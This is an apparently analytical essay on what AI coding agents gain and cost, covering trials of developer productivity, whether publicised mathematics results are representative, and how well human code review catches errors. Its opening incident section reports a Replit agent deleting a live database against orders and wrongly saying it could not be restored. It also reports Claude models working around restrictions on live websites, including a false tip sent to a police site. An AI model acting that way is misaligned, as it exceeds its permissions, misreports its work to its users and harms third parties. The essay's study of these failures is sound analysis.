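In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin discovered the loss himself and described it in public posts. The agent then told him the data could not be restored, but he tried a rollback anyway and it worked.

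Lemkin lost working time and some confidence in the product. Replit's chief executive apologised and offered him a refund, and the company began separating customers' development databases from their live ones. The loss would have been much larger if Lemkin had believed the agent's second answer and started to rebuild the records by hand. Users who see an agent make a serious mistake should check the damage independently.

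Amazon's case is harder to assess because the company disputes the cause. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system in December 2025, and that the agent had deleted and recreated the environment. A service that customers use to track their spending was down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. Amazon called the outage user error and blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions.

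Whether to use an agent depends less on who is to blame for an outage than on how often outages happen with and without the agent. Engineers caused outages long before they had agents. If a company has ten outages a year with manual changes and eleven with an agent making the same changes, the agent adds one outage a year, whoever set its permissions. If the company has nine with the agent, that is one fewer, even if the agent caused all nine. A single incident can't show which is true.

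Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the tip was marked as spam.

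Anthropic described the impact as minimal, and the financial cost probably was. But the risk fell on the police, who had not agreed to any test, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". If an investigator had followed up the tip, Anthropic could not have undone the wasted work. The company also lost useful tests along with harmful ones when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

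The delay matters because many errors keep doing damage until somebody finds them. An error that costs $100 a day costs $100 if someone notices it the next morning and about $6,000 after two months. On the twentieth day, it reaches the $2,000 that the running example assigns to every error. A firm can lower the cost of its errors by finding them sooner, even if the agent makes as many. The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts did little harm partly because it lasted less than a day after release.

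In all these cases the direct losses seem to have been modest. They don't show that agents' errors are generally cheap, because nobody has counted the runs that produced them or added up the errors that never became news. A firm can use its own record to put an upper limit on how often a certain kind of disaster happens, though this takes a long time. After n outputs without one, the firm can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. A rate of one in 10,000 was enough to wipe out the firm's profit when the error cost $20 million, and to rule out a higher rate the firm would need 30,000 outputs without such an error.

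### Which results become public

People hear about an agent's successes more often than about its failures. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. That total leaves out anything the company spent on problems the model didn't solve. If failures cost the same as successes, each result would have cost about $440 at a 45% success rate and about $2,150 at October's rate of 9.3%.

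Feng and colleagues see a similar problem with claims that AI is accelerating science. People who make these claims tend to cite cases where an AI system worked faster than a person would have. They leave out the hours people spent checking wrong answers, finding subtle mistakes and searching the literature to see whether the correct answers had already been published.

Surveys of published math results can't show how often AI succeeds, because mathematicians rarely write papers about attempts in which the model didn't help. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) collects research papers that report AI-assisted answers to open problems, and cautions that its list isn't a definitive count of problems solved.

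One remedy is to have someone else set the problems. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. OpenAI tried all ten. *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the company first thought six of its answers were likely to be correct, then withdrew one. Everyone knew in advance how many problems there were, so the failures were as visible as the successes. But ten problems is a very small sample, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

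Epoch AI built a larger set of open problems for the same reason. Its *About FrontierMath* calls the successes announced by July 2026 an "existence proof" that AI can make major contributions to mathematics, but says they leave several questions open. Mathematicians sort the benchmark's problems by significance before anyone solves them. This should make judgments of their importance more reliable, since developers may be tempted to call a problem important after their own model has solved it.

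Publicity distorts the record of errors in a different way. News outlets report a deleted database or a false tip to the police, but not a wrong code change that wastes an engineer's afternoon, although such changes are presumably far more common. The public record therefore overrepresents extreme outcomes, both good and bad, which makes agents' outputs look more heavy-tailed than they are.

### Importance takes time to judge

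Some celebrated results lose much of their value within days. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers publicised breakthroughs by GPT-5 on Erdős problems, but the model had found ten solutions that were already in the literature. These were useful to anyone interested in the problems, though worth much less than ten new proofs. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that there was a backlash and that an executive deleted a post. After the August 2026 release, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used other mathematicians' recent ideas without properly citing them.

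Other results hold up. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes it as the first historically significant Erdős problem that AI has resolved. OpenAI found the counterexample while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, so this large win also came from a search through many candidates.

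Gains tend to arrive later than losses, because somebody has to build on a result before its usefulness becomes clear. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in them could do new things, some of practical value. Anyone valuing the results in 2026 would have to put them close to zero, and that estimate could be wrong by an enormous amount.

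This makes it hard to apply Weitzman's rule for when to stop searching, which assumes that the searcher learns an option's value as soon as they examine it. A firm that learns an output's value only a year later has to guess that value when deciding whether to keep searching. If it discards every output that doesn't look valuable at first, it will probably discard some of its best ones.

### Can anyone measure the tail?

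Estimating a tail index requires a value for each output, all in the same unit. Azevedo and colleagues could estimate one for Bing because every experiment there used the same measure of successful searches. The mathematics records contain counts and opinions about importance, which are not enough to estimate one.

The counts do allow a conditional answer. Suppose the value of OpenAI's results follows a Pareto distribution, and that a result has to be worth at least k times as much to reach Fields Medal level as to count as a top 500 result. There were 90 results above the lower threshold and three above the higher one, so kᵃ = 90/3 = 30, and the tail index is

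a = ln 30 / ln k.

| Value of a Fields Medal level result relative to a top 500 result (k) | Implied tail index (a) |
| --- | --- |
| 3 times | 3.1 |
| 10 times | 1.5 |
| 19 times | 1.15, as at Bing |
| 30 times | 1.0 |
| 100 times | 0.74 |

So the same counts are compatible with a fairly thin tail or with one so heavy that it has no finite average, depending on k, which is a matter of opinion. None of these figures is a measured tail index for agents. They do suggest that the index is below 3, the level at which many quick checks become better than a few careful ones, because that only requires k to be a little above 3, and most mathematicians would probably put k much higher. This conclusion applies to the value of mathematical results, and a company's code changes may be distributed quite differently.

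The incidents provide even less information. Most have no published dollar loss, and none comes with a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

A firm could measure the tail of its agent's outputs by recording what each output eventually earned or cost. The usual estimate of the tail index a from k large outputs has a standard error of about a/√k. To distinguish an index of 1.5 from one of 1.15 with reasonable confidence, the firm would need about 70 large wins. If large wins make up 2% of outputs, the firm would have to check around 3,500 outputs, which would cost $525,000, and then wait to see what the wins were worth.

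## Do developers gain time once checking is counted?

An agent's record shows what it produced, but not how long the same people would have needed without it. A randomised trial can show that by assigning the AI to people or tasks at random. If the difference in time is too large to be luck, it most likely comes from the AI. Researchers have run several such trials with software developers, but they have mostly measured the developers' own work and left out their colleagues' reviewing.

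### Early trials of coding assistants

In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a simple web server as quickly as they could. Some of them used GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a person typed. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that the programmers with Copilot finished 55.8% faster. The programmers could see the automatic tests that the server had to pass, so checking took little time and no colleague had to review the code. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) adds that the task was unlike most software work and probably resembled much of the code in the AI's training data.

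Three later experiments followed 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and the less experienced ones gained the most. The gains also varied by company. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

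Becker and colleagues point out that such counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because developers can split the same work into smaller pull requests. The counts also leave out the time spent reviewing. If developers open 26% more pull requests and each takes as long to review as before, their colleagues spend 26% more time reviewing.

### METR's early 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues ran a trial at METR, a non-profit that studies what AI systems can do. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large open-source projects, which they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

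The developers first listed bugs to fix and features to add, and guessed how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Because METR fixed the list before the coin flip, developers couldn't make AI look better by splitting tasks up.

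On average, tasks took 34% longer when developers could use AI. Those tasks were slightly harder, though, since the developers had expected them to take 116 minutes by hand, compared with 106 for the others. To allow for this, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F,

where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The percentage change in time is then exp(β) − 1. It came to +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%.

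Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers thought they needed 80 minutes with it but actually needed 119.

A company that asked these developers whether the tool saved time would have got the wrong answer. After the trial, 69% of them kept using Cursor, so continued use would also have been a misleading sign of time saved. They may have had other reasons to like it. Some found the work less tiring with AI, which is worth something to them even if the work takes longer.

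### Where the time went

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. All of them said they had to modify AI code, 75% said they read every line of it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and doing the work by hand.

In screen recordings of 44 tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. If those shares hold for the whole trial, a task that took 119 minutes with AI included about 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. Without either, it would still have taken about 103 minutes, slightly longer than without AI. Developers also spent time writing prompts and were idle for more of the time, which seems to have used up the time they saved on writing code and looking things up.

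The 119 minutes include the time developers spent on changes after a colleague's review. This averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The total doesn't include the reviewer's own time. Counting that time would raise the slowdown above 19% only if AI-assisted changes took more than 19% longer to review, and METR did not measure whether they did. Becker and colleagues thought the pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI.

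The developers' expertise probably matters more. They lost more time on tasks they already knew well, as the break-even formula predicts. Suppose instructing an agent and reviewing its output takes 20 minutes. A newcomer who would need two hours to do the task by hand breaks even if the agent succeeds about 17% of the time, while an expert who would need 40 minutes breaks even at 50%. The early Copilot trial used a task that required no knowledge of an existing project, which may explain part of the difference between the results.

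Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, suggested another explanation: AI tools are harder to learn than people expect, and 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI. But a second developer later told METR that they also had long experience with it, and including that developer reduces the speedup for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

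Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, replied to Willison that developers in some of the earlier, positive trials had no more experience with their tools than those in this trial. He added that testing only heavy users of AI could make it look more useful even if it was no better, because they may have become worse at working without it.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because its models were much weaker than today's and developers usually worked alongside them instead of handing over whole tasks. The gap between how fast developers felt they were and what METR measured is harder to dismiss, since better models don't obviously make people better at judging their own speed.

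### The follow-up and the missing tasks

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026). The trial covers more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
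| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero. However, if the two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a shift as large as the one from +19% to −18% only about 2% of the time. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

The main problem is that developers left out the tasks where they expected AI to help most. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to persuade people to work without AI.

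Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured time saving. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. For 95 of them, AI reduces the time from two hours to 1.92, a saving of 4%. The other five each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The whole list would take 290 hours by hand and about 192 with AI, a saving of 34%. If the developer keeps the five long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is 4%.

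Even with all 100 tasks in this example, METR's method would find a saving of only about 14%. The regression averages the logarithms of the times, so a two-hour task counts as much as a 20-hour one. The 14% is a fair estimate of how much AI speeds up a typical task, but someone paying for the developer's hours would care about the 34% saving in total hours.

The size of the bias depends on how heavy-tailed the savings are. If the hours saved per task follow a Pareto distribution with tail index a and the top fraction q of tasks is missing, the average saving among the rest is

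(1 − q^(1 − 1/a)) / (1 − q)

times the true average.

| Tail index | Measured share of the true average, top 5% missing | Top 20% missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.15 | 34% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 52% |
| 3 | 91% | 82% |

If the tail index were 3, METR could leave out the best 5% of tasks and still estimate the gain fairly accurately. If it were 1.15, as in Bing's experiments, METR would miss two thirds of the gain. We don't know the index for hours saved by AI, and some tasks take longer with AI, which a Pareto distribution can't represent.

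The table also assumes that developers know exactly which tasks would benefit most, but they seem to know this only roughly. In the first trial, their forecasts were far too optimistic overall, but the slowdown was smaller on tasks where they forecast larger gains, and it disappeared where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time.

METR's public data from the follow-up show a similar pattern. The average speedup across all developers is about 6%. It is 12% for tasks where the developer expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% for the rest, and the developer who benefited most was about 25% faster. If half the tasks and half the developers are missing from the data, and the missing ones resemble those with the largest gains, the overall speedup rises to roughly 20%. These assumptions are generous, but the estimate is based only on tasks that developers submitted, so even 20%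 could be too low if they withheld many tasks like the 20-hour ones.

Developers who run several agents at once also find it hard to record their time. Suppose someone spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for an hour, then spends 20 minutes reviewing the result. The task needed 30 minutes of attention but took 90 minutes from start to finish. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, AI either halved the time or increased it by 50%, depending on which number the developer records.

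Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people give up on the hardest tasks, the ones they complete by hand are easier than average, which makes AI look worse. METR believes its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. That seems right for the withheld tasks, but some developers reported that the quality of their work differed with AI, which a time measurement can't account for.

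### Speed and value

In METR's trials, developers chose tasks first and then did them with or without AI. Outside a trial, having an agent also changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard the project could do without because it now takes an hour instead of two days. The agent saved almost two days on the dashboard but didn't add two days' worth of value.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, about how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. The questions about value included how long they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves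 without AI their team would have to hire to replace them.

Both answers can be true at once. Suppose a developer works 40 hours a week, spending 30 on important work, where AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, and ten on optional extras, where it makes them 7.5 times as fast. All of this would have taken 45 + 75 = 120 hours by hand, so the developer is three times as fast. But if extras that take an hour by hand are only a fifth as valuable as important work that takes an hour by hand, the week's output is worth 45 + 15 = 60 hours of important work done by hand, or 1.5 times as much as before. The extras still aren't a waste of time, because spending those ten hours on important work would produce the same value.

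For the same reason, a firm can't add up the hours an agent appears to save and multiply by an hourly wage. In this example, the firm would credit the agent with saving 80 hours a week when the true gain is worth 20 hours.

Time savings can also understate an agent's value. A $50,000 win on a task nobody would have attempted by hand saves no time, and trials of tasks developers already planned to do would not include it.

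The survey answers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did could be unusually enthusiastic. Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

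Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That spring, the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had cut their time by 20%, which would make them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed. The two groups answered different questions, so the trial doesn't prove that the survey respondents were wrong, but it is a reason to want a measurement that doesn't depend on memory.

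METR tried to estimate how much time its staff saved with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using 5,305 session transcripts that seven of them produced in January 2026. An AI model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR divided this by the time the person had spent and found savings between 1.5x and 13x for the seven people. The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly used one at a time.

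METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became. The AI model usually estimated longer times than people did, and people use agents mainly where they expect them to help. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the rest is 2.5 times as fast overall. The staff also did work they would otherwise have skipped, which made up about 47% of the estimated manual time in a sample of eight pull requests from one person.

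The method may also miss much of the checking. METR counted a ten-minute period as work only if the person typed a message to the agent during it. Suppose code that would take an hour to write without the agent takes 20 minutes of prompting, then 30 minutes of reading without sending a message. METR would record a saving of 3x, but the true figure is 1.2x. METR would also leave out any time a colleague spent reviewing the code.

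Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, approached the question from the amount of code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Kwa used a standard economic model in which total output is the product of code and other work, each raised to the power of its share of working time. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M, coding took a share β of the time, and other work stays the same, total output rises by a factor of

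M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, this is 2.83.

But eight times as much code may contain less than eight times as much useful work. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing eight by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and reduces the multiplier to about 2.1. Kwa also mentions code that people would never have written by hand, which might be worth 5–20% as much as their normal code. Kwa's overall estimate of the multiplier is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

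The formula assumes that the extra code takes no time from other work. If researchers had to spend a quarter of their other working time reviewing it, 2.83 would fall to 2.45. This calculation doesn't show how much review limits what companies release, but Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found across 718 firms that review does limit releases. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes developers whose coding activity rose by up to 180% while releases rose by 30%.

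Measuring the final product avoids some of these problems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. The assessment also had no comparison group without AI, so it is weaker evidence that AI caused the speedup than a trial would be.

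Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different measures of productivity, or something related, in research on AI coding assistants. A typical study used five. The studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things, so a firm should decide whether it wants faster tasks, more code or more valuable products before relying on any of these studies.

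### Trials with newer agents

Few developers now want to work without AI, so METR has tried comparing one AI model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants spent eight hours speeding up a program for training AI models. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

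Everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back tasks where AI would help most. But the pilot doesn't show how either group compares with people who have no AI. Its task was also unusually easy to check, because anyone can time a program to see whether it runs faster. The better model's advantage could be smaller when a person has to read the code to judge whether it is correct.

A trial that lasts a few hours can also miss delays that appear later. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 52 developers in which those with AI assistance scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it for explanations instead of handing over the work. A developer who doesn't understand last month's code will probably take longer to check this month's changes to it, but a trial that times only the first task would record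 a gain.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 2026) followed people for longer, though they were researchers, not professional developers. The company gave Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen social scientists who had not yet adopted a coding agent. This group used AI more than the control group for cleaning data (34% against 25%) and for testing whether results held up under different assumptions (39% against 28%). After six months, they had started 14% more projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Researchers who had already chosen to adopt agents produced more than those who hadn't, but they may have been more productive to begin with. Six months is short for social science, so some of the additional projects may still become papers.

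## How well do human reviewers tell good code from bad?

The firm in the running example pays $150 for a check that catches 80% of wrong outputs. Both numbers are invented, and the firm's profit depends heavily on them. Real detection rates are hard to measure because someone has to identify the errors that reviewers missed. Acceptance rates are much easier to find, but they don't measure correctness.

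### Formal inspections

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a method that IBM used to check programs before testing them. About four people study the program individually, then meet as a team. One of them, usually the programmer, paraphrases the code piece by piece while the others look for errors. They don't discuss how to fix them. A moderator writes a report within a day and later makes sure that the programmer has corrected every error. If the corrections change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

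The insurance company Aetna tried inspections in 1975 on a business program of 4,439 statements. Two programmers wrote it, and three to five people inspected first the design and then the code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and tests of the program's individual parts found another eight. Neither the acceptance test nor the first six months of use turned up any more. The inspections therefore caught 38 of every 46 errors found, or about 82%. The project took 46.5 days of programmers' time, including the inspection meetings, compared with the 62 predicted by Aetna's estimating software.

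This result comes from a single program, and the 46 errors per thousand statements include only those eventually found. If another ten per thousand were never found, the true detection rate was 68%. Fagan also mentions a case in which inspection found about two thirds of the reported errors.

Inspection was slow. For systems software, such as operating systems, Fagan suggested covering 125 lines an hour in individual study and 150 in the meeting. Aetna's inspectors covered 709 statements an hour in individual study and 539 in the meeting. At the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers, a four-person inspection of a 100-line change would cost about $880 at Fagan's pace and $200 at Aetna's. One person working alone would cost about $220 or $50.

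Fagan observed that most teams find fewer errors after about two hours, and recommended no more than two sessions of that length a day. At 150 lines an hour, a session covers 300 lines, so a change of 1,000 lines needs four sessions over two days. Someone who approves a change of that size in an afternoon has either read much faster or kept reading well past two hours. These are rules of thumb from the 1970s, but they suggest why a $150 check that works well on a small change may catch much less on a large one.

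### What lighter reviews find

Few teams now hold such meetings, and most rely on informal code review like that on GitHub. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, studied this kind of review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers from 16 product teams, sorted 570 review comments by subject, and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers.

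Programmers most often gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code (44%). But only 14% of the review comments were about defects, and most of those concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Only five comments dealt with security. Another 29% of the comments suggested improvements that didn't affect correctness, such as removing unused code or making code easier to read.

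The 14% is the share of review comments that concern defects, not the share of defects that reviewers catch. A reviewer who leaves one comment about a serious error and six about variable names would also have a figure of 14%, and may have caught every defect. The interviews are stronger evidence that reviewers miss things. Some developers complained that colleagues looked for easy problems, and one had often seen people comment on formatting while overlooking security faults.

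Bacchelli and Bird attribute this mainly to how hard it is to understand somebody else's change. Among the programmers, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which was generally deeper. Reviewers who know the code therefore find more problems per hour than those who don't. Microsoft's reviewers could also ask the author, which they did in 20% to 40% of cases. When an agent wrote the change, the person who requested it may not understand it much better than the reviewer does.

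### What maintainers do with agents' changes

Most recent studies of agents' pull requests draw on AIDev, a public dataset. According to *VeeReview* (2026), it contains 932,791 requests from 116,211 projects. Researchers usually work with a smaller selection from popular projects.

Acceptance rates vary widely between samples. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that people accepted 83.8% of agents' pull requests and 91.0% of human ones. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers rejected 46% of 3,225 bug fixes by four agents. That sample excludes OpenAI's Codex, which has one of the higher acceptance rates.

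*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected requests from a set of 9,799, of which maintainers had merged 63%. Two people classified each request independently and nearly always agreed. In 36% of the rejections, the agent had clearly failed, for example because tests broke or a reviewer said the change didn't work. Another 31% came from the way the project was run, either because someone had already made the same change or because the request had gone stale. The remaining 33% had no visible explanation.

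| Agent | Requests | Merged | Clear failures among inspected rejections | Implied clear failures among all requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | 3,989 | 71% | 48% | 14% |
| Devin | 3,380 | 54% | 24% | 11% |
| Copilot | 1,429 | 59% | 33% | 14% |
| Cursor | 788 | 71% | 68% | 19% |

The last column multiplies each agent's rejection rate by its share of clear failures. Devin has the lowest acceptance rate in the table and the lowest rate of clear failures. The samples are small, especially for Cursor, which had 22 rejections, so the order in the last column may be wrong. The table omits Claude Code because it had only eight rejections. Still, a firm that chose an agent by its acceptance rate could easily choose badly.

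An acceptance rate also can't show how good the reviewers are. If a share p of the outputs is good, the share that people accept is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d),

where d is the detection rate and f the false rejection rate. Perfect reviewers would accept 63% of the work of an agent that is right 63% of the time. Reviewers who never reject good work but catch only 62% of errors would accept the same share from an agent that is right 40% of the time, and then more than a third of what they merged would be wrong. People who approved 63% of requests at random would also fit the figure.

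*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that maintainers merged 45% of agents' pull requests when only AI systems had reviewed them and 68% when only people had. These merge rates don't show which group judged the code better.

### How often anyone reads the change

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted reviews of 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, only AI systems had reviewed another 23%, and a person had reviewed the remaining 16%.

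The difference in review rates largely disappears in projects with requests from both agents and people, where 71% of the agents' requests and 65% of the human ones had some kind of review. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of each. About 94% of people's comments on human requests were ordinary review comments, compared with 66% on agents' requests, where many of the others were instructions telling an AI tool what to do next. The "ordinary" category includes even comments that say only "thanks" or "done".

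*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the average project merged 34.5% of its agent requests and 30.5% of its human ones with no human review. These figures are much lower than Duma and colleagues', partly because they weight every project equally, so a project that merges a thousand unread agent changes counts the same as one that merges ten. The person who reviews an agent's request is most often the one who asked for it. They may read every line and still share the agent's misunderstanding of the task if their own instructions caused it.

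A missing review doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since a developer may have studied it on their own computer before opening the pull request. But the time between opening and merging limits how much anyone could read after that. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, half of the merged agent requests were merged within 1.23 hours, compared with 1.04 hours for human ones. In 1.23 hours, one person following Fagan's schedule for systems software could study and inspect about 84 lines, or about 380 at Aetna's pace, if they started as soon as the request arrived and did nothing else.

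Code review also seems to be getting less thorough, even for changes made without AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked open-source AI research projects from early 2024, before those projects used agents. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had dropped to 36% of their early 2024 rate on changes made with AI and to 46% on the rest. About 80% of the changes made without AI still had a formal review by someone other than the author, so people kept reviewing but commented less per line. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, or the changes may have become longer and more repetitive. For people running fleets of agents, the share of changes formally reviewed by someone else fell below 30%.

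Other evidence suggests that agents' code takes more work to review when people do engage with it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human code. If each round took the same time, a review that costs $150 for human code would cost about $168 for AI-generated code.

### Errors found after merging

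Faults that appear after a change is merged give some idea of what reviewers missed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) linked merged changes to later fixes, which human annotators and an AI model then verified. The odds that a merged change needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people working on the same projects over the same period. If 10% of human changes needed fixing, about 15% of agent changes would.

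Agents don't look worse on every measure, however. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged requests for 90 days and counted reverts, in which developers undo a change entirely. Developers reverted Codex's changes about half as often as human ones and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. Revert rates for the other three agents did not differ significantly from the human rate. The two studies can both be right, because an error may be worth repairing without being bad enough to undo the whole change. The repairs may also take people little effort, since the agent that wrote the code made about 70% of the verified fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?*, although a person may have had to find the problem first.

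Counting later fixes misses errors that nobody notices, and it makes widely used code look worse than it is because more users find its bugs. Automatic tools check all the code, but for a narrower range of faults. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used one to check 1,210 bug fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged. Most of the problems found would make the code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe, and code that passed review was not reliably good.

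These records allow a rough estimate of the detection rate. Clear failures made up 36% of the rejections that Peralta and colleagues inspected, and so about 13% of all requests. Counting the unexplained rejections as caught errors too raises this to 25%. Nobody knows what share of the merged changes was wrong, but each guess implies a detection rate:

| Share of merged changes that were wrong | Detection rate, clear failures only | Detection rate, including unexplained rejections |
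| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 68% | 80% |
| 20% | 51% | 67% |
| 30% | 41% | 57% |
| 40% | 34% | 50% |

The table gives reviewers credit for failures that automatic tests found, so people reading the code without tests would do worse.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as agents make fewer of them. Psychologists have found a similar pattern, called the prevalence effect, in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. In an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

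*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate two possible reasons people miss more targets when targets are rare. People might become worse at telling targets from everything else (lower sensitivity), or they might demand more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). The criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while the change in sensitivity was small and could have been chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger criterion shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

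Expertise doesn't seem to help much. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

Applying this to code is an extrapolation, because the experiments in the meta-analysis used letters, shapes, objects, simulated baggage and medical images. A code reviewer has to work out what a program does rather than spot a shape, and can run tests. The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, whereas a code reviewer may wait months to hear about a missed error. In some classification experiments without feedback, people did the opposite and counted more things as targets as real targets became rarer. Reviewers who did the same would reject more good code as an agent improved.

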